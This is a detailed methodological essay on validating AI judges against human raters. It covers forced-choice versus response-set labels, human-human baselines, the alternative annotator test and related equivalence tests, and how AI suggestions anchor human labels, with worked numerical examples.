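| | Human raters | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only Yes is reasonable | 30% | 30% |
| Only No is reasonable | 30% | 30% |
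| Both are reasonable | 40% | 40% |
| Forced choice: Yes | 30% | 70% |
| Forced choice: No | 70% | 30% |

The humans and the judge interpret the item identically, but their majority ratings are opposite. Soft labels still leave a squared error of (0.3 − 0.7)², or 0.16, on "Yes". If the developer compares response sets instead, the error is zero, because "Yes" appears in 70% of both the human sets and the judge's.

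*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the published paper, cites survey research in which people and language models had different response biases. If a comment could be read as an insult, for example, a moderator might give the writer the benefit of the doubt, while a cautious model might flag it.

### From interpretation to label

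Guerdan and colleagues break an observed label down into three parts. The rater has a stable response set, meaning the options they would consistently endorse if they worked carefully. Error can change it, because a tired rater may overlook an option or tick one by mistake. Forced selection then reduces the resulting set to a single answer. For one item, the shares of raters who give each answer are:

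O = F E θ*

Here θ* lists the share of raters with each stable response set. The matrix E contains the probability of each recorded set given each stable set, and F contains the probability of each forced choice given each recorded set.

In the example, θ* is 30% only Yes, 30% only No and 40% both. Suppose a tenth of the raters who consider only Yes reasonable misread the comment and record only No. The recorded sets are then 27% only Yes, 33% only No and 40% both. Under forced selection, everyone who recorded both chooses No, so the final labels are 27% Yes and 73% No. A developer who sees only these labels might conclude that nearly three-quarters of raters reject Yes, when 70% of all raters would have accepted it on a careful reading.

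### Why the response sets cannot be recovered

A task is underspecified when it has more possible response sets than answer options. On a Yes-or-No question, forced choice gives the developer one number, the share of raters who answered Yes. Describing the share of raters with each of the three response sets takes two numbers, since the shares add up to 100%. Different groups of raters can therefore produce the same labels. All three groups below answer 30% Yes and 70% No.

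| Only Yes | Only No | Both | Forced choice of the "both" group | Share who consider Yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | All No | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | None in this group | 30% |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | Half Yes, half No | 60% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when nobody makes mistakes, forced choices identify the response sets only if the task is fully specified. Recruiting more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 30% who choose Yes. Knowing how people choose between reasonable answers isn't enough either. Even if the developer knew that everyone in the "both" group said No, that group could be anywhere from 0% to 70% of raters, so the share who consider Yes reasonable could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

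What the developer needs is the share of people who answered No but also considered Yes reasonable. The paper calls this share β. If y is the share who answered Yes, and everyone who answered Yes considered it reasonable, then:

Share who consider Yes reasonable = y + β(1 − y)

In the worked example, β is 40/70, or about 57%, which gives 0.3 + 0.57 × 0.7, or 70%. To estimate β, the developer has to ask at least some raters the question in both formats.

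### Filtering content and estimating prevalence

Guerdan and colleagues evaluate each agreement measure by how well the judge chosen with it performs two tasks that require a yes-or-no decision about every item. An output counts as toxic if the share of response sets that include "toxic" reaches a threshold τ, which the developer chooses as a matter of policy.

In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to allow or suppress. Decision consistency is the share of items on which the judge's ratings and the human ratings lead to the same decision. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates how common a property is, such as the share of attacks that make a chatbot produce toxic text. Bias is the share of items the judge marks positive minus the share the humans mark positive.

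A judge can be good at measuring how often a chatbot is toxic but poor at filtering its answers, or the reverse. Suppose people flag 20 of 100 outputs as toxic. Judge X also flags 20, but only 10 of them are the same outputs, so its prevalence bias is zero and its decision consistency is 80%. Judge Y flags only 10, all of which people also flag, so it underestimates prevalence by 10 percentage points but its consistency is 90%. X is the better choice for measurement, and Y is the better choice for filtering.

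Which judge is best also depends on the agreement measure. Suppose we compare the judge in the worked example with a second judge that rates Yes as reasonable only 30% of the time and answers Yes 20% of the time under forced choice.

| | Original judge | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice majority matches the human majority | No | Yes |
| Squared error on forced choices | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Squared error on response sets | 0.00 | 0.16 |
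| Decision matches the human decision at τ = 50% | Yes | No |

A developer who validated these judges with forced choices would pick the rival, which makes the wrong filtering decision by the response-set standard.

Guerdan and colleagues show that for any two measures, some set of ratings exists on which they rank two judges in opposite orders, unless a better score on one measure always means a better score on the other. Their proof puts all the weight on a single item, so it shows that reversals are possible but not that they are common.

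### The first experiments

To test when reversals matter, the researchers simulated human raters with randomly generated response sets, then created judges by adding different amounts of random variation. Agreement with the majority label was unreliable for choosing a judge when people and judges favoured opposite answers in doubtful cases. Measures that compared the whole distribution of forced choices were more reliable.

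They then tested five AI judges on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The dataset contains only forced choices, so they assumed values of β from 0 to 0.4 and calculated the human decisions each value would imply. The table shows decision consistency at τ = 50% for the two judges that led at different values of β. The last column gives the judge with the lowest squared error on response sets, and its consistency.

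| β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small | Chosen by squared error on response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% | Mistral Small (6%) |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% | Mistral Small (26%) |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% | Mistral Small (52%) |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (79%) |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (96%) |

Agreement with the majority label chose Claude at every value of β. The first version's headline figure of 34% comes from β = 0.3, where Claude's consistency was 55% and Mistral Small's was 84%. But in the same table, the proposed alternative, squared error on response sets, never chose the best judge, and at low values of β it chose a very bad one.

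A judge that flagged every comment would get the same scores as Mistral Small. According to a later version of the paper, the researchers selected Civil Comments items with an "observed agreement level" between 0.2 and 0.5. If this level is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, every comment would count as toxic at β = 0.4, since even a 20% share would become 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 52%. Mistral Small's perfect consistency would then mean that it flagged everything. Its 6% at β = 0 would mean that people flagged only 6% of the comments, so a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 94%, far above Claude. On this reading, Mistral Small overtook Claude because a higher β made nearly every comment count as toxic, not because it judged the comments better.

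The selection of comments would also help explain why raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated prevalence of toxicity. At a 50% threshold, this change affects only comments that between about 47% and 50% of raters had called toxic. Such comments would be unusually common in a sample chosen for disagreement.

Guerdan and colleagues defend β = 0.3 as plausible by estimating β for the judges. The values were 0.44 for Mistral Small, 0.32 for Claude, 0.11 for Mistral Large, 0.06 for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They point out that the two highest values belong to the models whose ratings were closest to people's. The spread is good evidence that judges handle doubtful cases differently, but weak evidence about people, since Guerdan and colleagues themselves argue that people and models may settle these cases in different ways.

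### Eleven tasks and nine models

In the conference version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues cover 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. They report that, in the worst case, standard validation with forced choices selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. An intermediate version had eight models and a figure of 30%.

Besides toxicity, the tasks included three on inference (how one statement relates to another), four on the quality of summaries, one on factual accuracy and two on chatbot conversations. The number of human ratings per item ranged from three on some tasks to 100 on the inference tasks. For the summaries, the researchers reduced a five-point scale to two options because five options allow 31 response sets, too many to estimate from eight ratings per summary.

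Guerdan and colleagues report in their code documentation that reversals between forced-choice rankings and performance on the two tasks were common. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice. Testing more tasks makes the result less dependent on one unusual sample of comments. In these experiments, squared error on response sets selected much better judges than forced-choice measures did.

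The researchers reconstructed the human response sets, though, by applying an assumed β to existing forced choices. They used the results both to define the correct decisions and to calculate the squared error. In the main comparison, the response-set measure therefore used exact information about how the simulated people had handled doubtful items, while the forced-choice measures did not. A second version had to estimate this information from 200 paired ratings and also worked well, but those pairs presumably came from the same reconstruction. The experiments show how much a developer could lose if people resembled the model. Measuring the loss with real people would require asking them for response sets.

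### Whether picking one answer adds information

One argument for forced choice is that the final pick is part of the rater's judgment. If raters find both answers reasonable but choose No to give the writer the benefit of the doubt, a platform may want that caution. In that case, the judge in the worked example would make the wrong decision even though it interprets the comment as people do.

The response-set decision also depends on which rule the platform chooses. In the example, 70% of raters consider Yes (toxic) reasonable, and 70% consider No reasonable. The platform removes the comment only because its rule is to remove comments when enough raters consider Yes reasonable. If it instead kept every comment for which at least half the raters considered No reasonable, it would keep this one.

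Guerdan and colleagues answer that response sets give the developer explicit control over doubtful cases through τ, whereas forced choice leaves the decision to each rater, and nobody can tell afterwards how they made it. Their argument seems right when the label records whether a policy applies, because raters can report which readings are reasonable and the policy's author can decide how to treat doubtful cases. It is less convincing when a user has to choose between two answers, because that choice is the preference the developer wants to predict, even if the other answer was also acceptable.

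Raters may also understand "reasonable" differently, with one ticking any reading they can imagine and another ticking only those they would defend. If the instructions don't define the term, a developer may mistake these different standards for different interpretations of the item. The developer also has to use response sets in the finished product, because a judge validated on response sets may behave differently when deployed with a forced-choice prompt.

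### Equal error rates and other assumptions

Guerdan and colleagues assume that raters with the same stable response set have the same error rates on a given item. They make a similar assumption about how raters choose one answer from a set. Neither assumption is realistic, since some raters are more careful than others, and some avoid accusing people of toxicity.

For a fixed rater pool, the equation O = F E θ* holds even if raters differ, as long as F and E contain the pool's average rates, because it adds up the routes by which raters reach each answer. The differences matter when a developer applies one pool's rates to another. Suppose crowdworkers and policy specialists both answer 30% Yes and 70% No. Among those who said No, the share who also considered Yes reasonable (β) is 57% for crowdworkers but only 10% for specialists. In total, then, 70% of crowdworkers and 37% of specialists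 consider Yes reasonable. A developer who used the crowdworkers' β for both pools would flag the item for specialists too, even though 63% of them don't consider Yes reasonable.

Using one β for every item also ignores that some items are more ambiguous than others. People who call a borderline insult "not toxic" may often consider "toxic" reasonable too, but hardly anyone would for "thanks, great article". With β = 0.3, the reconstruction would still imply that 30% of raters considered it reasonable to call that comment toxic. The rule would then suppress the comment at τ = 30%, though not at τ = 50%.

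The published reconstruction tables move a share β of the people who answered No into the group that considers *only* Yes reasonable, even though they presumably considered No reasonable too. This doesn't change the decision about Yes, but it changes the squared error if the calculation includes both options. In the worked example, it would lower the share of raters who consider No reasonable from 70% to 30%.

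In the simulations, human error usually had less effect on which judge won than forced selection did, even when raters recorded the wrong response set 30% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that quickly collected, noisy response sets can still rank judges well, and they cite a lemma in support. But the lemma's condition is wrong as printed. Suppose 70% of careful raters would answer Yes to a fully specified question, and mistakes reduce the recorded share to 50%. One judge answers Yes 70% of the time and another 40%. The first judge matches the careful raters exactly, but against the recorded labels its squared error is 0.04 and the second judge's is 0.01. The recorded labels therefore rank the second judge higher, even though the lemma's condition holds.

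The ranking on a single item stays the same only if the recorded share remains closer to the better judge than to the worse one, which here means above 55%. The simulated judges differed from people at random, so human mistakes rarely favoured one of them systematically. A real judge could share people's mistakes, for example by missing the same sarcasm, and would then look better than a judge that noticed it. The first version of the paper acknowledges that error can reverse rankings under some conditions.

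### "Maybe" options and the labelling budget

The simplest remedy for a Yes-or-No question is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever they think both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some raters may use "maybe" to mean "slightly toxic" or "I didn't understand the comment". With it, the labels in the worked example would be 30% Yes, 30% No and 40% Maybe, which is the full distribution of response sets. The analyst also has to keep "maybe" separate from Yes and No. In Civil Comments, the data that Guerdan and colleagues could recover combine "not toxic" with "hard to say", so raters who were unsure are counted as having said No.

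A rater in a pairwise comparison may choose "tie" because the two answers are equally good, or because either could be better depending on what the user wanted. A tie therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more than one rating is reasonable. With three or more options, letting raters tick every reasonable answer is more practical than having a separate label for each combination. Guerdan and colleagues think ticking all reasonable answers may be easier than choosing one on simple questions but slower when there are many options, and they call for more research on the burden on raters.

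Fully specifying the task can also save money. In the first version's simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task selected judges about as well as three ratings per item on an underspecified one. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the agreement measure or removing the effects of forced selection. With one rating, the decision to allow or suppress an item differed from the whole population's decision 30% of the time.

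These results support improving the answer format before paying for more raters, then collecting about three ratings per item if the budget allows. They don't show whether 600 labels are better spent on 200 items with three raters each or on 600 items with one, because the simulations defined the budget as ratings per item rather than total labels. The answer depends on whether the developer wants to compare judges or make decisions about individual items.

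A developer who already has forced-choice labels can still use them. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 ratings in both formats to estimate β. If 70 of the 100 raters answer No and 40 of those also consider Yes reasonable, the estimate of β is 40/70, or 57%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Collecting the paired ratings from the same rater pool and checking clear and borderline items separately would avoid some of the problems with using a single β.

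If new ratings are impossible, the developer can calculate the results for a range of β values and check whether the same judge wins throughout. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that rankings produced by AI judges without gold-standard scores usually account for random variation in the scores but ignore uncertainty about the judge's quality. In both cases, a ranking that changes under plausible assumptions shouldn't be reported as a single result.

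As a last resort, Guerdan and colleagues recommend using Jensen-Shannon divergence on the forced choices. In the Civil Comments test, the judge selected using KL divergence was either Claude or Mistral Small, depending on which distribution came first. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it is symmetric, but it can't recover the missing response sets. In the worked example, the divergence from the human forced choices is about 0.12 for the judge with the same interpretations as people and 0.01 for the other judge, so the developer would still choose the other judge.

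## How the choice of raters sets the pass mark

A developer has to decide how much agreement between a judge and human raters is enough. The usual criterion is the human-human baseline, so a judge is good enough if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. This is reasonable up to a point, because it allows for rater error. If raters are right 80% of the time, a judge that never errs will agree with each of them on only 80% of items. If half the correct answers are "yes", its Cohen's kappa with each rater will be 0.60, so a fixed requirement, such as a kappa of 0.8, would reject it.

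*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* applies the baseline to its hardest distinction, whether a chatbot keeps, softens, drops or replaces a claim that a user has challenged. Because the judge's kappa of 0.52 was close to the experts' 0.54, the paper infers that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself. But the judge's kappa comes from 320 responses and the experts' from only 100 of them. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100, and the judge matched their shared label on 31 of those 69 (44.9%). Even if it had matched the first expert on every disputed response, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with the second expert's 69. The judge did much better when the four labels were merged into "keep" and "drop", matching the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time.

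### Why weak raters lower the bar

Suppose every item has a correct yes-or-no label. The judge gives it with probability *a*, each rater gives it with probability *r*, and all errors are independent. Two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Judge with rater: ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Rater with rater: r² + (1 − r)²

Subtracting the second from the first gives (2r − 1)(a − r). If the raters do better than chance, this is positive whenever *a* is larger than *r*. The criterion therefore requires the judge to be as accurate as the raters, however accurate they are. The table shows the result for a judge that is right 85% of the time. The kappas apply when half the correct labels are "yes".

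| | Raters right 80% of the time | Raters right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with a rater | 71% | 81.5% |
| Raters agree with each other | 68% | 90.5% |
| Judge's kappa with a rater | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Raters' kappa with each other | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The judge fails in the column where its own agreement is higher. A developer could get the judge to pass by recruiting worse raters.

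Weak raters also make the comparison less sensitive, because the factor 2r − 1 shrinks towards zero. Raters who are right 55% of the time agree with each other on 50.5% of items and with a judge that guesses at random on 50%, a difference too small to detect with a validation set of ordinary size.

If the raters share their errors, the baseline can be too high instead. Suppose they all overlook the same fault in a fifth of the items and are otherwise right. They agree with each other every time, so a perfect judge, which agrees with them on 80% of items, fails, while a judge that overlooks the same faults passes. (Raters who have all seen the same AI suggestions can inflate the baseline in a similar way.)

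### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out.
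3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the rater's result, because a judge is cheaper than a person. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every rater, correct for having run several tests, and count the judge's wins. It passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

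For example, suppose the judge and two raters call a comment toxic and a third rater does not. Leaving out the third rater puts the judge ahead on that item, because the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither. Leaving out either of the other two produces a tie, because that rater and the judge gave the same label.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets, whose raters ranged from crowdworkers to experts. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are old now, but the procedure does not depend on them. It improves on comparing kappas by giving weight to each rater's view, instead of reducing the labels to a majority vote, and by accounting for sampling error.

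The test proposed by Calderon and colleagues still depends on the rater pool. It assumes that no gold labels are available, so it scores the judge and one rater against the labels of the remaining raters. With three raters and independent errors, the expected gap between the judge's score and the rater's is (2r − 1)(a − r), where a is the judge's accuracy and r is each rater's. Given enough items, a judge can therefore pass if its accuracy is above r − ε/(2r − 1), where ε is the margin the test allows the judge.

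| Raters' accuracy | Agreement between raters | Judge accuracy needed with no allowance | Judge accuracy needed if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 63% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 10% |

On 100 items with this allowance, the 85% judge would usually pass against the weaker raters in the earlier example and usually fail against the experts. In the last row, even a judge that was wrong almost nine times in ten could pass, which is absurd. When raters barely agree, a good label matches theirs only slightly more often than a bad one does, so a fixed allowance permits a much larger loss of accuracy. Adding raters helps because the majority of the remaining raters is then right more often. A developer with weak raters should also choose a smaller allowance.

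The original test is designed for datasets in which the same raters label every item. Omar and colleagues designed a test without that requirement, and they report that about 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of their setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

### Blending in with the raters

Two other tests from 2025 treat resemblance to a human rater as the goal. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers as wrong, partly right or right. Three trained raters with relevant expertise did the same. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the raters' average score, which 36 judges achieved. The second step compared the judge's average kappa with the three raters to the raters' kappas with each other:

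z = (judge's average kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. Of the 27 that passed, 16 had a negative *z*, which means they agreed with the raters less than the raters agreed with each other. They passed only because the test allows a shortfall of up to one standard deviation.

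That standard deviation comes from just three pairs of raters. If all three pairs had a kappa of 0.80, the standard deviation would be zero and any judge below 0.80 would fail. If one rater became careless and the two pairs that included them fell to 0.60, the mean would be 0.67, the standard deviation 0.09 and the pass mark 0.57. A careless rater therefore lowers the pass mark both by reducing the mean and by increasing the standard deviation. Han and colleagues reduced this risk with a 350-task pilot, in which raters had to reach 80% accuracy before they could continue.

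Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying. In the simple model above, a judge that is more accurate than the raters will agree with them more than they agree with each other, but so will a judge that has learned the majority's habits, including its mistakes. The researchers suggest testing such judges on items with unambiguous answers, which would separate the two explanations. The top-ranked judge, Mixtral 8x22B, was one of the four models that wrote the answers, so self-preference is another possible explanation.

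He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one rater at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for the group. The model passes if the average change in either direction is significantly smaller than a permitted margin. The researchers set that margin at a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who had labelled the same items. As a control, they replaced raters with random labels.

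| | Film ratings | Truth of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Permitted margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on films and failed on political statements. He et al. conclude that models are better substitutes for people on matters of preference than on fact-checking. The result on political statements is poor evidence for this, because random labels came closer to passing than the model did. They lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the margin. The raters agreed so little with each other that even a bad substitute could hardly lower their agreement.

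A bad substitute is also harder to notice in a larger group, because the effect of replacing one rater shrinks in proportion to the number of raters, according to the paper's derivation. The political group had 43 raters. The margin also grows when the two human groups differ more in how well their members agree, so inconsistent raters can make the test even easier to pass.

Every political statement in this dataset already had a verdict from an expert fact-checker, so the researchers could have tested whether the model was right. For fact-checking, that matters more than whether the model resembles crowdworkers who agree with each other only slightly more than chance. Resemblance is a more sensible goal for film ratings, because people can't be wrong about what they enjoyed. A model can also fail an equivalence test if it raises agreement by more than the margin, whereas it can fail Omar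 and colleagues' test only by lowering agreement.

### Professionals and law students

Using professionals as raters should make the pass mark harder to reach. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of legal and financial questions. Experts wrote criteria for each question, and an AI judge decides whether a response meets each one. To choose the judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models grade responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks.

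| | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The best judge roughly matched the experts, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it cost less to run.

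This is much better evidence than parity with a weak crowd, but an expert baseline kappa of 0.589 still leaves room for many errors. If half the criteria were met and all errors were independent, that kappa would mean each expert was right about 88% of the time, and GPT-4.1's kappa would mean it was right about 89% of the time. The experts' true accuracy would be lower if they sometimes made the same mistake, and some of their disagreements would not be mistakes if they arose because a criterion had two defensible readings.

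Expert training doesn't guarantee a useful baseline. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to reason about freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges rated how thoroughly each response handled the four steps of the legal test, comparing it with the Court's reasoning.

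The students' ratings were within one point of each other on the five-point scale 87% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.09, because most ratings were 4 or 5 and the students did not consistently rank responses that differed slightly. The judges agreed with each other far more, with an alpha of 0.41, but their correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were consistent with a pattern shared among models rather than with human judgment, and that the judges cannot simply replace human raters.

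The conclusion is prudent, but ratings this noisy can't show that the judges were wrong. If we treat the alpha of 0.09 as the typical correlation between two students, even a judge that scored every response perfectly would correlate with the average of three students at only about 0.48. The best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.33.

Under the usual criterion, all three judges would have passed, even though the researchers advise against relying on them for this task. By the same rough calculation, the judges' correlations with an individual student were between 0.10 and 0.21, all above the students' 0.09 with each other. A validation set with more weak responses would have given both the students and the judges clearer differences in quality to detect. The judges did well at the narrower task of comparing the study's three ways of prompting GPT-5.4, since every judge and every student ranked the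 three in the same order.

### How many people a model is worth

All these tests average over the whole validation set, so a judge can pass while missing the few items the developer most needs it to catch. Tang and Qu (2026) measured this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and the benchmark labels one as acceptable. Some of these labels are doubtful, so benchmark makers ask native speakers to check them. Tang and Qu tested whether three recent models could check them instead.

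The study's English data had 348 pairs with about 20 human judgments each. The study drew panels of one, three and five raters, compared each panel with the majority of the remaining raters, and scored the models in the same way. On 19 pairs, no more than half of all the raters supported the benchmark's label. The F1 score measures how well each panel or model found these doubtful labels, and it also penalises false alarms.

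| | Agreement with the majority | Doubtful labels found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 0.24 |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 0.33 |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Models choosing between the sentences | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 0.15–0.22 |
| Models rating each sentence separately | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 0.15–0.25 |

The models that chose between the sentences were better than five people on overall agreement, but worse than one person at the task they were supposed to do. A program that approved every label without reading the sentences would have agreed with the majority on about 95% of pairs but found no doubtful labels.

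No model, with any prompt, was worth more than one person on F1, in English or in a larger set of 1,693 Quebec French pairs. But the English set had only 19 doubtful labels, so the estimates are imprecise. The best model's F1 was 0.077 below that of three people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.304 below to 0.150 above. Under the criteria Tang and Qu had registered in advance, this was only a "weak pass" for their claim that models fall short of a three-person panel.

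The main AI checker's false alarms are stronger evidence. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on pairs whose labels most people supported. The models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs the checker had flagged than on those it had accepted. In one Quebec French example, 92% of native speakers preferred a sentence with "copinages" to one with "plugs". Six of the seven AI checkers (including a panel of three models) disagreed, and most of the tested models agreed with those six.

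Deleting the flagged pairs raised the tested models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. A Dutch replication, with the method fixed beforehand, found a smaller increase of 1.6 points. The ranking of the tested models barely changed. A benchmark maker who used AI checkers could therefore still compare models but would overestimate how well they know the language.

### What a pass permits

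Passing one of these tests supports using the judge in place of one more rater from the same pool, on similar items and with the same instructions. Calderon and colleagues go further, writing that researchers can then "confidently rely on" the judge's labels. This is reasonable if the alternative was a single rater per item, but many projects use a majority vote. Five raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, produce a majority label that is right about 94% of the time. A judge that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than any one of them but would still make the labels worse if it replaced all five. Running the judge five times would not help much, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

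The tests also count every error equally, though some may matter more to a developer than others. Missing a dangerous dose, for example, is worse than misjudging a clumsy sentence. Calderon and colleagues propose a version of their test for imbalanced labels, but a developer still has to decide which errors are serious and make sure the validation set includes enough cases where the judge could make them.

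A judge that passes against one pool of raters may fail against another, so the developer should choose the pool before seeing the judge's results. When raters are labeling facts or applying a rule, the developer should also set a minimum standard that does not depend on the raters, in case they are careless. For example, the judge might have to catch 95% of the answers already known to contain a dangerous error.

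Cost is a weaker reason to use an easy pool here than when labelling a whole dataset, because the alternative annotator test can work with 150 labels, from three raters who each label 50 items. At the rate in Gienapp and colleagues' study, 150 crowd labels would cost about $9. A developer who plans to have the judge grade thousands of medical or legal answers should also be able to afford 150 expert labels.

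## Human labels made with AI suggestions in view

Developers who want cheaper labels sometimes show raters a model's answer and ask them to correct it. This becomes a problem when they use the resulting AI-assisted labels to validate a judge. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a habit that psychologists call anchoring. If that answer came from the judge, its agreement with the raters partly measures how much it influenced them. (Some raters also use AI without saying so, but here the developer supplies the suggestions.)

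### How a suggestion raises agreement

Suppose a rater working alone would agree with the judge on a share A of the items. If the rater sees the judge's labels first, copies them on a random share t of the items and decides independently on the rest, agreement becomes:

A′ = t + (1 − t)A

If A is 70% and the rater copies half the time, agreement rises to 85% even though the judge is no better than before. Cohen's kappa follows the same formula when the judge and the rater use each label equally often, so on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question it would rise from 0.40 to 0.70.

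The human-human baseline also rises, but by less. Two raters who would agree on 70% of items unaided will agree on 77.5% if each independently copies the same suggestions half the time. A judge whose agreement with the raters only equalled the baseline before would now be at 85%, which is 7.5 points above the new baseline.

Raters are sometimes right to copy a suggestion, because it can point out something they missed. But agreement rises by the same amount whether the suggestions corrected the raters or misled them, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which happened.

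### Crowdworkers with suggested themes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The experiment used 200 quotes from each of two series of recorded community conversations, one in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic and one in Boston about local problems before a mayoral election. Five workers labelled each quote, choosing the themes that applied from a fixed list of 20 for New York or 41 for Boston. A theme entered the reference label if at least three of the five chose it.

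A control group saw only the quotes. For the New York quotes, three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions in different formats: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or answers already highlighted on the form. Another group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B. The Boston quotes were a partial replication, with a control group and a group that saw a plain list from GPT-4.

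The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the New York workers also chose. The ranges cover the three formats.

| Workers who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Workers accepted most of the tags even when told that they came from AI. Highlighting the answers on the form produced the most unanimous choices.

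Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the majority labels, using F1 averaged over the 20 themes. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The increase varied by theme. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82 on trust in community organisations but stayed at 0.81 on discussion of the post-pandemic future, presumably because the model and the unaided workers already agreed about that theme.

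The suggestions also changed what the labels showed about the conversations. Unaided workers found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers with GPT-4's plain list found 19. A researcher studying people's motives would have ranked reliance on data joint second in its category instead of last.

Labels would not be independent of the judge even if the suggestions came from a different model. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against labels from unaided people. If raters had copied every GPT-4 label, Llama's score would have risen by 0.18 even though none of the suggestions came from Llama. The paper's main comparison scores each model only on labels made with its own suggestions, so it doesn't show how much of this increase would occur with real raters.

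The results also do not suggest that the workers stopped paying attention. They failed 11.6% of the questions that tested whether they understood the task, with no significant difference between the conditions. Workers with suggestions took longer per quote (66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions on the New York quotes, compared with 54 without), although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. Workers with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers. A developer who relied on attention checks, completion times and raters' confidence would have found little cause for concern.

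The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided workers had only low or moderate agreement with one another, and someone checking a quote for 20 themes can easily overlook one. The true number of quotes about data may be closer to 19 than to 4. To find out, someone would have to examine the disputed quotes without knowing what GPT-4 had suggested.

### Whether experts anchor less

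Experts' labels can also move toward a model's suggestions, even though experts have more knowledge to check them against. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions in view. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 unaided and 0.72 with the suggestions. By the formula above, copying the model on half of their decisions would produce roughly this rise.

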